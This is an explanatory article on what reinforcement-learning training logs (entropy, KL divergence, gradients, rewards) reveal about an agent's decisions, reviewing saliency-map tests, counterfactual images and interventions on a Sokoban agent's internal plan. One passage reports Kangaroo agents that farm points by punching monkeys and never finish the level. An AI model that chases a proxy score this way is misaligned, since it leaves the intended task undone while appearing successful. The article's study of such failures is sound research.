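# What training signals reveal about a reinforcement-learning agent's decisions: entropy, action stability, gradients and rewards

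## How reinforcement learning works and what a training run records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, the environment changes, and the result is scored with a number called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more likely. Researchers have used the method to teach computers to play Atari games and Go, to control robots, and more recently to make large language models better at mathematics and programming.

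Training can take millions of steps, too many for anyone to watch, so the software logs summary statistics such as how random the agent's choices are, how large each adjustment is, and how much reward it receives. Engineers mostly use these numbers to check whether training is working. Some tools also present them as insight into how the agent makes its decisions, which is a stronger claim.

### The loop, on a cart with a pole

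The cart-pole task is a common exercise for beginners. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart. At each step the agent receives the state, which is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and picks one of two actions, push left or push right. The programming library rl_traits, which includes a copy of the task, lists these state variables and actions. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the task's official documentation, every step earns a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Total reward therefore equals episode length, unlike in most tasks.

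OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard vocabulary. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. An untrained cart-pole policy pushes left or right with a probability of about one half each, wherever the pole is. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. It is often discounted, which means that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step and balances the pole for all 500 steps has an undiscounted return of 500. At γ = 0.99 its discounted return is about 99, so a large gap between the two figures on a dashboard does not necessarily indicate a fault.

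The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the pole leans right and the policy pushes right 80% of the time. If pushing right is worth 62 and pushing left is worth 52, the state is worth 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 52 = 60, and the two advantages are +2 and −8. Pushing right is the greedy action, the one with the highest score. An agent has no access to these true averages, so it learns value estimates from experience, and these can be wrong.

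### How experience becomes an update

Q-learning learns the Q-values directly. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced its neural-network version, the deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs one Q-value estimate per action. The agent normally takes the greedy action, but takes a random one with a small probability ε to keep exploring. It stores every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, and the training procedure draws random samples from that memory. For each sample, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the target includes the network's own estimates, errors can compound.

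Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities instead. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a cycle. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the value network or critic, supplies value estimates, and from these the procedure computes an advantage for each action. The optimizer then goes over the batch several times, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Reusing a batch saves data, but the advantages describe the old policy and grow stale as the new one moves away from it. Clipping is the remedy. With ρ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

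min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ε, unrelated to DQN's, is often 0.2. If the old policy pushed right with probability 0.5 and the push had a positive advantage, this expression grows until the probability reaches 0.6 and then goes flat. For a push with a negative advantage it goes flat at 0.4. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

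Clipping limits the incentive to move further, but it does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). All actions share one network, so an update for another sample can push a probability well past 0.6. In the logs from *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 40 to 64% of the ratios hit the limit with PPO and a variant of it, and the KL divergence ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. With TRPO, an older method that enforces its limit, the divergence stayed below a target of 0.01.

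A language model roughly fits the same scheme. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token appended. When the model finishes its answer, a verifier, such as a program that compares the answer with a known solution, gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Earlier tokens get no reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same setup. The expected return is then the probability of a correct answer. The cart-pole agent gets a reward at every step, but the language model gets a single reward for perhaps thousands of tokens, with no indication of which ones mattered.

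Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) suits this situation because it needs no critic. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the group's scores serve as the baseline. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for one implementation, defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. GRPO otherwise resembles PPO, including its use of clipping.

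### The signals in a log

Training libraries differ in what they print, but most of it comes from four places.

| Where it comes from | Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy entropy | How evenly the probability spreads over the actions: 0 if one action has all of it, ln N if N actions share it equally (0.69 for cart-pole) |
| Policy | KL divergence | How far the action probabilities have moved, either since the last update or from a fixed reference model |
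| Optimizer | Gradient norm | Length of the vector of parameter changes that an update calls for |
| Optimizer | Clip fraction | Share of samples whose probability ratio has passed the clipping limit |
| Optimizer | Policy loss, total loss | Value of the formula that the optimizer minimizes |
| Environment | Reward, return, success rate | How well the episodes went |
| Environment | Episode length | Steps per episode; for a language model, tokens per answer |
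| Value network | Value loss | Average squared gap between value estimates and the returns they should match |
| Value network | Explained variance | Share of the variation in returns that the estimates account for: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a constant guess |

A GRPO run has no value network, so the last two rows don't apply to it. Hugging Face adds some metrics that apply only to language models, such as the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share of samples in groups where every answer received the same reward.

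Nearly all of these numbers are averages over a batch. Hugging Face's entropy figure, for example, is a mean over the tokens of all the answers, so each point on the curve averages over a very large number of choices.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things in different libraries. Stable-Baselines3, a general training library, defines "entropy loss" in its *Logger* documentation as the negative of the entropy, so it rises as the policy becomes less random. In the solar-cell runs, PPO's entropy loss rose from −71.8 to −55.1 as its policy became less random. RLinf, a library used for robot tasks, defines entropy loss in its *Training Metrics* documentation as the entropy itself. Stable-Baselines3 computes KL divergence between the old and the new policy, while Hugging Face computes it against a reference model, and only if the user has switched on a penalty that is off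 by default. Reward also needs careful interpretation. RLinf divides the reward per step by the length of the episode, and its developers recommend using the success rate instead.

The sample log in the Stable-Baselines3 documentation shows an explained variance of 0.999 and a mean episode reward of −227. The value network predicts the agent's returns almost perfectly, but explained variance does not measure whether those returns are good.

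### Why a falling loss does not mean progress

In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and the loss measures its error on them, so a falling loss is a good sign. OpenAI's *Part 3*, on policy optimization, gives two reasons why a falling loss can mislead in reinforcement learning. First, the policy generates its own data, so each update changes the examples on which the next loss is computed. Second, the policy loss does not measure performance. It is constructed so that its gradient, at the current parameters, points towards higher return. After one step in that direction this no longer holds, and further steps on the same batch can lower the loss while performance collapses. OpenAI concludes that "the loss function means nothing", and Stable-Baselines3 gives a milder warning about its own policy loss.

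Value loss can even rise as the agent improves. When a cart-pole agent goes from lasting 20 steps to lasting 200, it reaches states that its value network has never seen, with larger returns than the network has had to predict, so the network's errors grow. Januszewski's *How to Make Sense of the Reinforcement Learning Agents?* shows this in a simulated humanoid. The loss on its Q-values climbed just as its return began to rise, and the loss later fell. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* likewise describes an early rise in value loss as typical when an agent encounters new rewards.

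The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* describes a run in which the loss was zero but the reward and the gradient norm were not. GRPO's arithmetic can produce this. Right after the model writes its answers, every probability ratio equals 1, so each answer contributes its advantage to the loss. The advantages within a group sum to zero by construction, so if all answers are weighted equally, the loss is zero whatever the model has written. The gradient multiplies each advantage by a different direction in parameter space, so its terms do not cancel, and the model learns.

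### What the tools display and what their makers claim

*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) presents Vizarel, a tool built because existing visualization software assumed a fixed dataset, while a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own. The user loads a saved policy, runs it for a number of episodes and opens linked panels. Pointing at a moment in the plot of actions shows a picture of the state at that moment. Another panel maps the stored experience in two dimensions, with larger dots where the value estimates were further off, and selecting a cluster shows the distribution of its actions or rewards. The stated aim is to answer questions such as which sequence of events caused a behaviour and which states most affect the policy. The worked example gives a more modest result about training. For an agent controlling a simulated running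 robot, strongly varying errors in the value estimates suggest that the critic overestimates, a known fault with known fixes.

RLInspect goes further in its vocabulary. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, start from the observation that reward can rise while a model gets worse, and offer four modules as a fuller view of its behaviour:

- The state module projects the states that the agent has visited onto a plane, and separates those where it explored from those where it exploited what it had learned.
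- The action module takes a fixed set of states and tracks "action confidence" (one minus the normalized entropy), the change in chosen actions between updates, and the divergence between successive policies.
- The agent architecture module plots the distributions of weights, biases and gradients, mainly to catch gradients that vanish.
- The reward module plots averages and volatility, along with the standard deviation of episode rewards divided by their mean, which Kalra and colleagues interpret as the agent's attitude to risk.

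All the illustrations come from a single cart-pole agent. Kalra and colleagues use them to trace a drop in performance to a problem with the gradients, but they don't test whether "confidence" or the risk ratio predicts what the agent will do in a given state. The ratio seems doubtful in this task because an unskilled agent that drops the pole at unpredictable moments will score high on it even if it doesn't favor risky actions.

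*UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that explains the reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train language models. It covers five algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, using runs of a small Llama model on mathematics problems. The first of its three views is a circular plot of the whole run. The second shows the answers at one training step, with each token coloured by whether the update will raise or lower its probability, and the third shows the formula behind that colour with the actual numbers filled in. At step 242 of the GRPO run, one prompt asks for the larger of two numbers with a difference of 3 and a sum of 31. Every answer in the group is 17, which is correct, so the rewards are identical and the advantages are all zero. Every token therefore stays white, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Cho and colleagues contrast UNIPO with monitoring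 services such as Weights & Biases, which chart many metrics but do not show how the algorithm works. UNIPO calculates exactly why an update will favour a token, but it does not explain why the model wrote 17 in the first place.

The libraries mostly give technical definitions of what they log. One exception is Twinkle, a recent library for language models, which logs a "policy confidence", the exponential of the average log-probability of the tokens. Other developers have moved towards showing individual cases. *GlyphBench* (2026) has a replay screen that shows the agent's observation, written reasoning, action and reward together, and the dashboard in *LEGO-RL* (2026) breaks the average reward down into tasks that improved and tasks that got worse. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts five earlier visual toolkits as part of research on explanation, while noting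 that some of them help experts debug.

### Performance, health and reasons

People use such a log to answer three questions. One is whether the agent performs well, which they can judge from the environment's own figures, such as episode length for the cart or the share of correct answers for a language model.

Most practical advice about training signals concerns whether training is healthy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, pairs suspicious patterns in PPO logs with likely causes, such as a learning rate that is too high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, says warning signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. For the cart-pole task, a walkinglabs tutorial treats falling value loss, falling entropy and a KL divergence below 0.01 as signs of healthy training.

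Januszewski argues that watching an agent reveals little about why it chooses its actions, and that engineers therefore need metrics that "tell WHY the agent performs in a certain way". He lists value estimates and policy entropy as metrics of what the agent is thinking. In his best example, a football-playing agent's lowest action scores fell below −1, which should have been impossible. His program had never initialized an array, so some scores were values left over in the computer's memory. The metric led him to this bug, but it did not show why the agent chose any pass or shot.

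## What counts as explaining an agent's decision

Someone who asks why a football-playing agent shot instead of passing could want to know which players' positions it reacted to, what would have made it pass, what result its play tends towards, which training matches led it to shoot from there, or whether it would shoot again against a different defence. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. An engineer may know exactly which pixels triggered a shot and still be unable to predict what the agent will do on another pitch.

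### Five questions in one

Explaining an agent's decision usually starts with identifying which features of the input state the action depended on. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found agents that rely on the opponent's paddle, although anyone watching a strong agent would assume that it follows the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the better guide.

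Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish features that influence an agent's action, the return it collects, and its predictions of that return. They argue that earlier work often mixed these up. On the cart with a pole, the pole's angle might decide the next push, while the cart's distance from the edge matters more for how long the episode lasts. Beechey and colleagues measure influence with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Their method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each becomes known, and averages that change over every possible order. Their introductory example is a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill, so the smallest party has as much influence as the others, and each has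 a Shapley value of one third.

People often want to know why an agent chose one action rather than another. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) train a network to generate game images and use it to look for a minimal change to the current image that makes the agent switch to a chosen alternative. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent moves left and shoots, but moves right when one enemy is removed. In a user study, people without expertise in machine learning identified a flawed agent more effectively with these images than with similar frames from the real game. The images explain single actions, and Olson and colleagues leave long-term strategy to future work.

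Strategy matters when we ask what outcome the agent pursues. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and free her joey from a gang of monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. These agents score fairly high but do not complete the level.

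An explanation can also identify the past experiences that led the agent to act as it does. For Pong, these would probably include the many training games in which the opponent's paddle followed the ball. Training-data attribution methods estimate which past experiences contributed most to a behaviour.

The remaining question is what the agent would do if the situation changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 224 altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a motorway, and one altered version stops all the cars. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both it and an altered version. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games in the study, while the agents scored lower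 in most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average across a larger set of altered games stayed above that of human experts. A fall in score shows that the agent depended on something the change disturbed, but a more specific change is needed to identify it.

### Why an average does not settle them

The argument against reading an agent's reasons off a dashboard has three premises:

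1. A dashboard number is an average over many states or updates.
2. Agents that decide on different grounds can share that average.
3. A number that does not vary with the grounds cannot identify them.

So nobody can tell from such a number alone why an agent chose an action. The premise about averaging is true of nearly everything in a standard log. The last premise is a matter of logic. For example, a temperature of 39 °C fits many infections, so a doctor who knows only the temperature cannot name the infection. The middle premise is the most open to doubt, since agents with different grounds might always differ somewhere in the log.

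A small example shows that they need not. An agent faces two doors, one red and one blue, and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the red one. Throughout training, the red door is on the left. Let c be +1 when the red door is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let p be a constant input of 1, which allows the agent to favour the left whatever the colours are. The agent goes left with probability

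P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁c + w₂p))

where w₁ and w₂ are the learned weights. The colour agent has w₁ = 2.2 and w₂ = 0. The position agent has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2.2. During training c and p both equal 1, so both agents go left 90% of the time.

| | Colour agent | Position agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Red door on the left (training)** | | |
| Probability of going left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Policy entropy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
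| Average return | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Red door on the right (new)** | | |
| Probability of going left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Policy entropy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average return | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gradients match as well. When an agent goes left in training, the gradient of the log-probability of that choice is (1 − 0.9) × (c, p) = (0.1, 0.1) for both agents. The two agents' complete logs would be identical until somebody moved the red door.

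Real networks can come close to this. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks on the same data, changing only the random seed, to drive a simulated taxi that had to finish five jobs without running out of fuel. Gross and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found 82 networks that behave identically and always finish. But when they ranked the input features by their influence on each network, fuel came second for some of these networks and the taxi's horizontal position came second for others.

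The difference mattered when the task grew from five jobs to seven. Five networks that had been indistinguishable now had probabilities of finishing of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. This is fairly strong evidence that networks can perform equally well while choosing actions on different grounds, with two reservations. First, the networks learned by imitating an optimal policy, not from rewards, although maze agents trained on rewards can also pursue different goals when only the random seed differs. Second, Gross and colleagues compared the chosen actions, so the networks' entropies may have differed.

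### How far finer numbers help

Training signals don't have to be averaged, because software can record the entropy, action probabilities and value estimates for each state separately. Olson and colleagues describe earlier methods that use such per-state values to choose which moments of a game to show a human viewer, by finding the states where the actions' Q-values differ most. A large difference indicates a state where the choice of action greatly affects the agent's expected return, and a batch average cannot identify such states.

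A per-state figure still does not show why the agent chose its action. The two-door task has only one training state, so the per-state figure equals the average, and it is the same for both agents. The taxi networks chose the same action in every reachable state. Finer records help only if the agents differ in some recorded situation, and there is no such situation when a spurious cue always appears with the intended one during training.

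A better version of the reply is to intervene, comparing the numbers before and after a deliberate change. Once the red door is on the right, the probability of going left distinguishes the two agents. But the number is now the result of an experiment, and most of the effort goes into designing that experiment. Somebody had to suspect that colour and position were the rival explanations, and then build a situation in which they predict different actions.

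The choice of readout also matters, because entropy alone cannot distinguish the two agents after the swap. It stays at 0.325 for both, since it does not depend on which of the two actions is more probable. Entropy would, however, distinguish a third agent, with both weights at 1.1. This agent also goes left 90% of the time in training, but after the swap its two inputs cancel, so it picks a door at random and its entropy rises to 0.69. Plain gradient training from zero weights would produce this mixed agent, since every update changes both weights by the same amount.

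### Testing saliency maps in Atari games

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input image, brightest where changes to the image most affect the network's output. Each map covers a single state and specific input features, so it should be much better evidence of why the agent chose an action than an average on a training dashboard. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use these maps and whether the resulting explanations hold up.

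Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about agents that cite saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treat the bright areas as what the agent focuses on. Forty also explain the agent's behaviour, and only three come with any additional experiment. One paper, for instance, says a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. One of the three claims with an additional experiment concerns a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorized its route. When researchers placed an extra pellet right beside the route, the agent went past without eating it.

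Atrey and colleagues wanted tests of that kind. The methods that produce saliency maps also change the image, for example by blurring a small patch or painting over an object, but they often produce an image that the game would never render. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game's state and had the game render the new image, using Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games with adjustable parameters. A good change preserves the concept under test while moving other things around. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally alter something else that matters, as when an experimenter teleports the player to a new position. They also restated each explanation in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

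#### Breakout: aiming at the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall and hit the bricks at the top from there, and many people have described this as aiming. The saliency map seems to support this description, because the tunnel is bright on it.

If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the brightness at the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it grew. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left together with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness evidently depends on where things are on the screen, so the map is not evidence that the agent aims. The agent may still aim, since the experiment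 did not measure where it sent the ball.

#### Amidar: the score on the screen

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Oddly, the displayed score was often as bright on the agent's map as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might use the score to tell which move comes next.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, typically because the agent died early, and reward fell when the numbers were out of order. The score's brightness on the saliency maps stayed close to the original pattern. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27, whether or not it was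 statistically significant. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives three of the four a p-value below 0.001.

So the agent did depend on the score, as the bright area suggested. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, and its brightness was a poor predictor of how much harm a given change would do.

#### Amidar: enemies nearby

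Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies close to the player tended to look brighter on the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, they measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and then moved the enemies. On the object-masking maps, distance had practically no effect on brightness (the correlations after moving the enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04).

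In the blur-based maps of the recorded frames, all five enemies got slightly brighter as they came closer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the relation remained statistically significant for only one of the five. The recorded data alone would have given modest but consistent support to an explanation that the intervention mostly failed to confirm.

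The study covers two games and one training method, so it can't show how often saliency maps mislead in general. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

#### Pong: hiding the opponent

In Pong, the map would have misled people about the agent's overall strategy. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for ordinary deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays sensibly. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent went on playing, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play.

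Two further results are good evidence that the original agents relied on the opponent's paddle, and weren't simply confused by an unfamiliar picture when it was missing. Delfosse and colleagues had a second version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, and Blüml and colleagues report that altering the opponent's behaviour lowers performance too. Delfosse and colleagues also trained an agent whose decisions a person can follow step by step, without giving it the opponent's position. It could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible paddle, so the altered task was still solvable.

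### Altering a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Changing the input shows what an agent depends on, but not what happens between the input and the action. To find that out, researchers have to change the network's internal activity. The best examples so far come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Because the player cannot pull boxes, one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps.

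Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the boxes move. Agents of this design solve more puzzles when they get extra computing time before the first move. Planning would explain this, but so might a large stock of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself, in three steps.

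First they trained probes, small linear classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. The probes did far better from the activations than from the board, which suggests the network had already computed this information.

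When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends over successive rounds of computation, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

At this point the evidence was only predictive. The activations might record a plan without influencing the moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same type of agent, cites the standard way to test this, which is to change the activations so that the probe's output changes and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

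Bush and colleagues did this on 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and on another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They took the direction in activation space that the probe associates with "never" and added it at the squares of the short route. They also added the direction for the first step of the long route at the square where that route starts. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

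| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe direction | Agent's own route: random direction | Box route: probe direction | Box route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions, used as a control, also sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of cases on most layers, with very large differences from one random direction to another. The 56% for box routes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the third layer, the contrast with random directions is hard to explain away. The test is also demanding because the agent must finish the puzzle by a route the experimenter picked in advance. Almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, but damage rarely produces such a specific new behaviour.

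In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found that no probe is necessary, because individual channels show directly where a box or the agent will go. Each channel is a grid of numbers that match the squares of the board. When they wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they wiped 37 randomly chosen plan channels, so the number of channels does not account for the difference.

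Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different next step. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. They conclude that the earlier probes had partly picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks they had trained from different random seeds.

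Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of route length in the agent's plan channels. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its plan grows by a few squares at a time, and a short route is the first to connect. They used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward for each step in this version of Sokoban, so an engineer who knew the reward rule would naturally suppose that it compares route lengths. An agent that does compare lengths could have much the same reward curve, so the curve may not show which method an agent uses.

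These results concern small networks and mainly one game, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Language models are harder to test this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that the effect of adding a direction to a language model's activations varies with the layer, the strength and the prompts. It also warns that this steering may suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation.

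*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the method in both directions to a small Qwen model trained on mathematics. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find those that reinforcement learning has strengthened. Adding these features to the original model tests whether they are sufficient for the new behaviour, and removing them from the trained model tests whether they are necessary. One grader scores the answers for the required format and another for correct reasoning, to distinguish features that only improve the layout from those that improve the mathematics.

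## What policy entropy says about a single choice

Januszewski and RLInspect both treat policy entropy as evidence of how an agent decides. The entropy in a single state is more likely to describe a decision than the average shown on a dashboard.

### The formula and its neighbours

In a state s with N available actions, the entropy of the policy is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all N actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy runs from 0, when one action has all the probability, to ln N, when all are equally likely. For a language model with 130,000 possible tokens, the maximum is about 11.8 nats.

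People often use entropy as a stand-in for the probability of the top option (one meaning of "confidence") or for the margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities. The three can disagree badly:

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6, and 400 others at 0.001 each | 3.07 | 0.6 | 0.599 |
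| 100 options at 0.01 each | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the third row, the favourite is 600 times as likely as any other option, yet the entropy is more than four times that of an even split between two options. The entropy is high because the rare options together hold 40% of the probability. The margin also has a limitation, because it is zero whether two options are tied or a hundred are.

The action gap is a difference in value, measured in units of return. For the leaning pole in the first section, the gap was 10. A DQN agent that takes a random action 10% of the time chooses the better push in that state with probability 0.95, so its entropy is 0.20 nats. If the gap were 0.01, the entropy would still be 0.20 nats, because it depends only on the exploration setting.

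Entropy also doesn't measure how little an agent knows. An agent that has driven two equally good routes thousands of times may choose between them at random, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although it has nothing left to learn about either. Conversely, when the red door moves in the two-door example, the position agent faces a situation it has never encountered, but its entropy stays the same.

### RLInspect's confidence score

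RLInspect, by Kalra and colleagues, computes action confidence from the Q-values. A softmax gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a). Confidence is one minus the normalized entropy of these probabilities (entropy divided by ln N), averaged over a preset list of states.

The score depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions and a value gap of 0.1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475, and the confidence is about 0.002. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the gap becomes 10 and the confidence rises to about 0.999, but the greedy action stays the same. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) describes the same problem with comparing agents by their value gaps, which can be arbitrarily large because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy.

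The softmax also doesn't usually describe how the agent acts. An agent trained by Q-learning normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small the gap to the next one, so it can have a confidence near zero even if it always makes the same choice.

Kalra and colleagues also offer a proof that confidence tends to 1 as a well-behaved algorithm converges. It runs as follows:

1. When the reward is positive and the action is optimal, the learning target is higher than the current value estimate, so the update raises the estimate.
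2. A higher estimate means a higher softmax probability, and therefore lower entropy.
3. With continued training, confidence keeps rising until one action has all the probability.

The first step holds only while the estimate is too low. Once the estimate matches its target, the error is zero and the estimate stops rising. Kalra and colleagues rely on this in their next proof, where they let the error go to zero to show that the agent's actions settle down. The second step does not account for the other actions, whose values may be rising just as fast. The third step does not follow, because a quantity can rise forever and still level off below 1.

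The claimed limit is impossible when the action values are finite. With two actions whose values differ by a gap g, the better action's softmax probability is 1 / (1 + e^−g), which is below 1 for any finite g. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the true values are finite, and so is the gap. For example, if the values converge to 10.0 and 9.5, the better action has a probability of 0.62, and the fully trained agent's confidence stays at about 0.04.

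Kalra and colleagues demonstrate the score on the cart with a pole, where the limit can be as low as zero. When the pole is nearly upright, an ideal agent can push the cart in either direction and still keep the pole balanced. Both pushes then have the same value (100 at γ = 0.99, if episodes have no time limit), so the gap is zero and so is the ideal agent's confidence. An agent with inaccurate value estimates would score higher. The ideal agent would score close to 1 only where just one of the two pushes can save the pole.

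In the paper's own run, confidence fell from episode 650 onwards, while the chosen actions changed more and the policy diverged faster between updates. The changes in actions and policy are good evidence that something had gone wrong, but a fall in confidence alone could also come from value estimates shrinking without changing any choice.

### Policies that do become certain

Convergence to certainty is a real result for a different kind of agent. In softmax policy gradient, the numbers that go into the softmax are free parameters, called logits, and they do not have to match any return. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the simplest case, a single state with known rewards. Each update adds to an action's logit

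η π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, r(a) the action's reward and r̄ the policy's current average reward. As long as the policy sometimes picks worse actions, the best action's reward is above average, so its logit keeps growing. If there is a unique best action, its probability tends to 1. The shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

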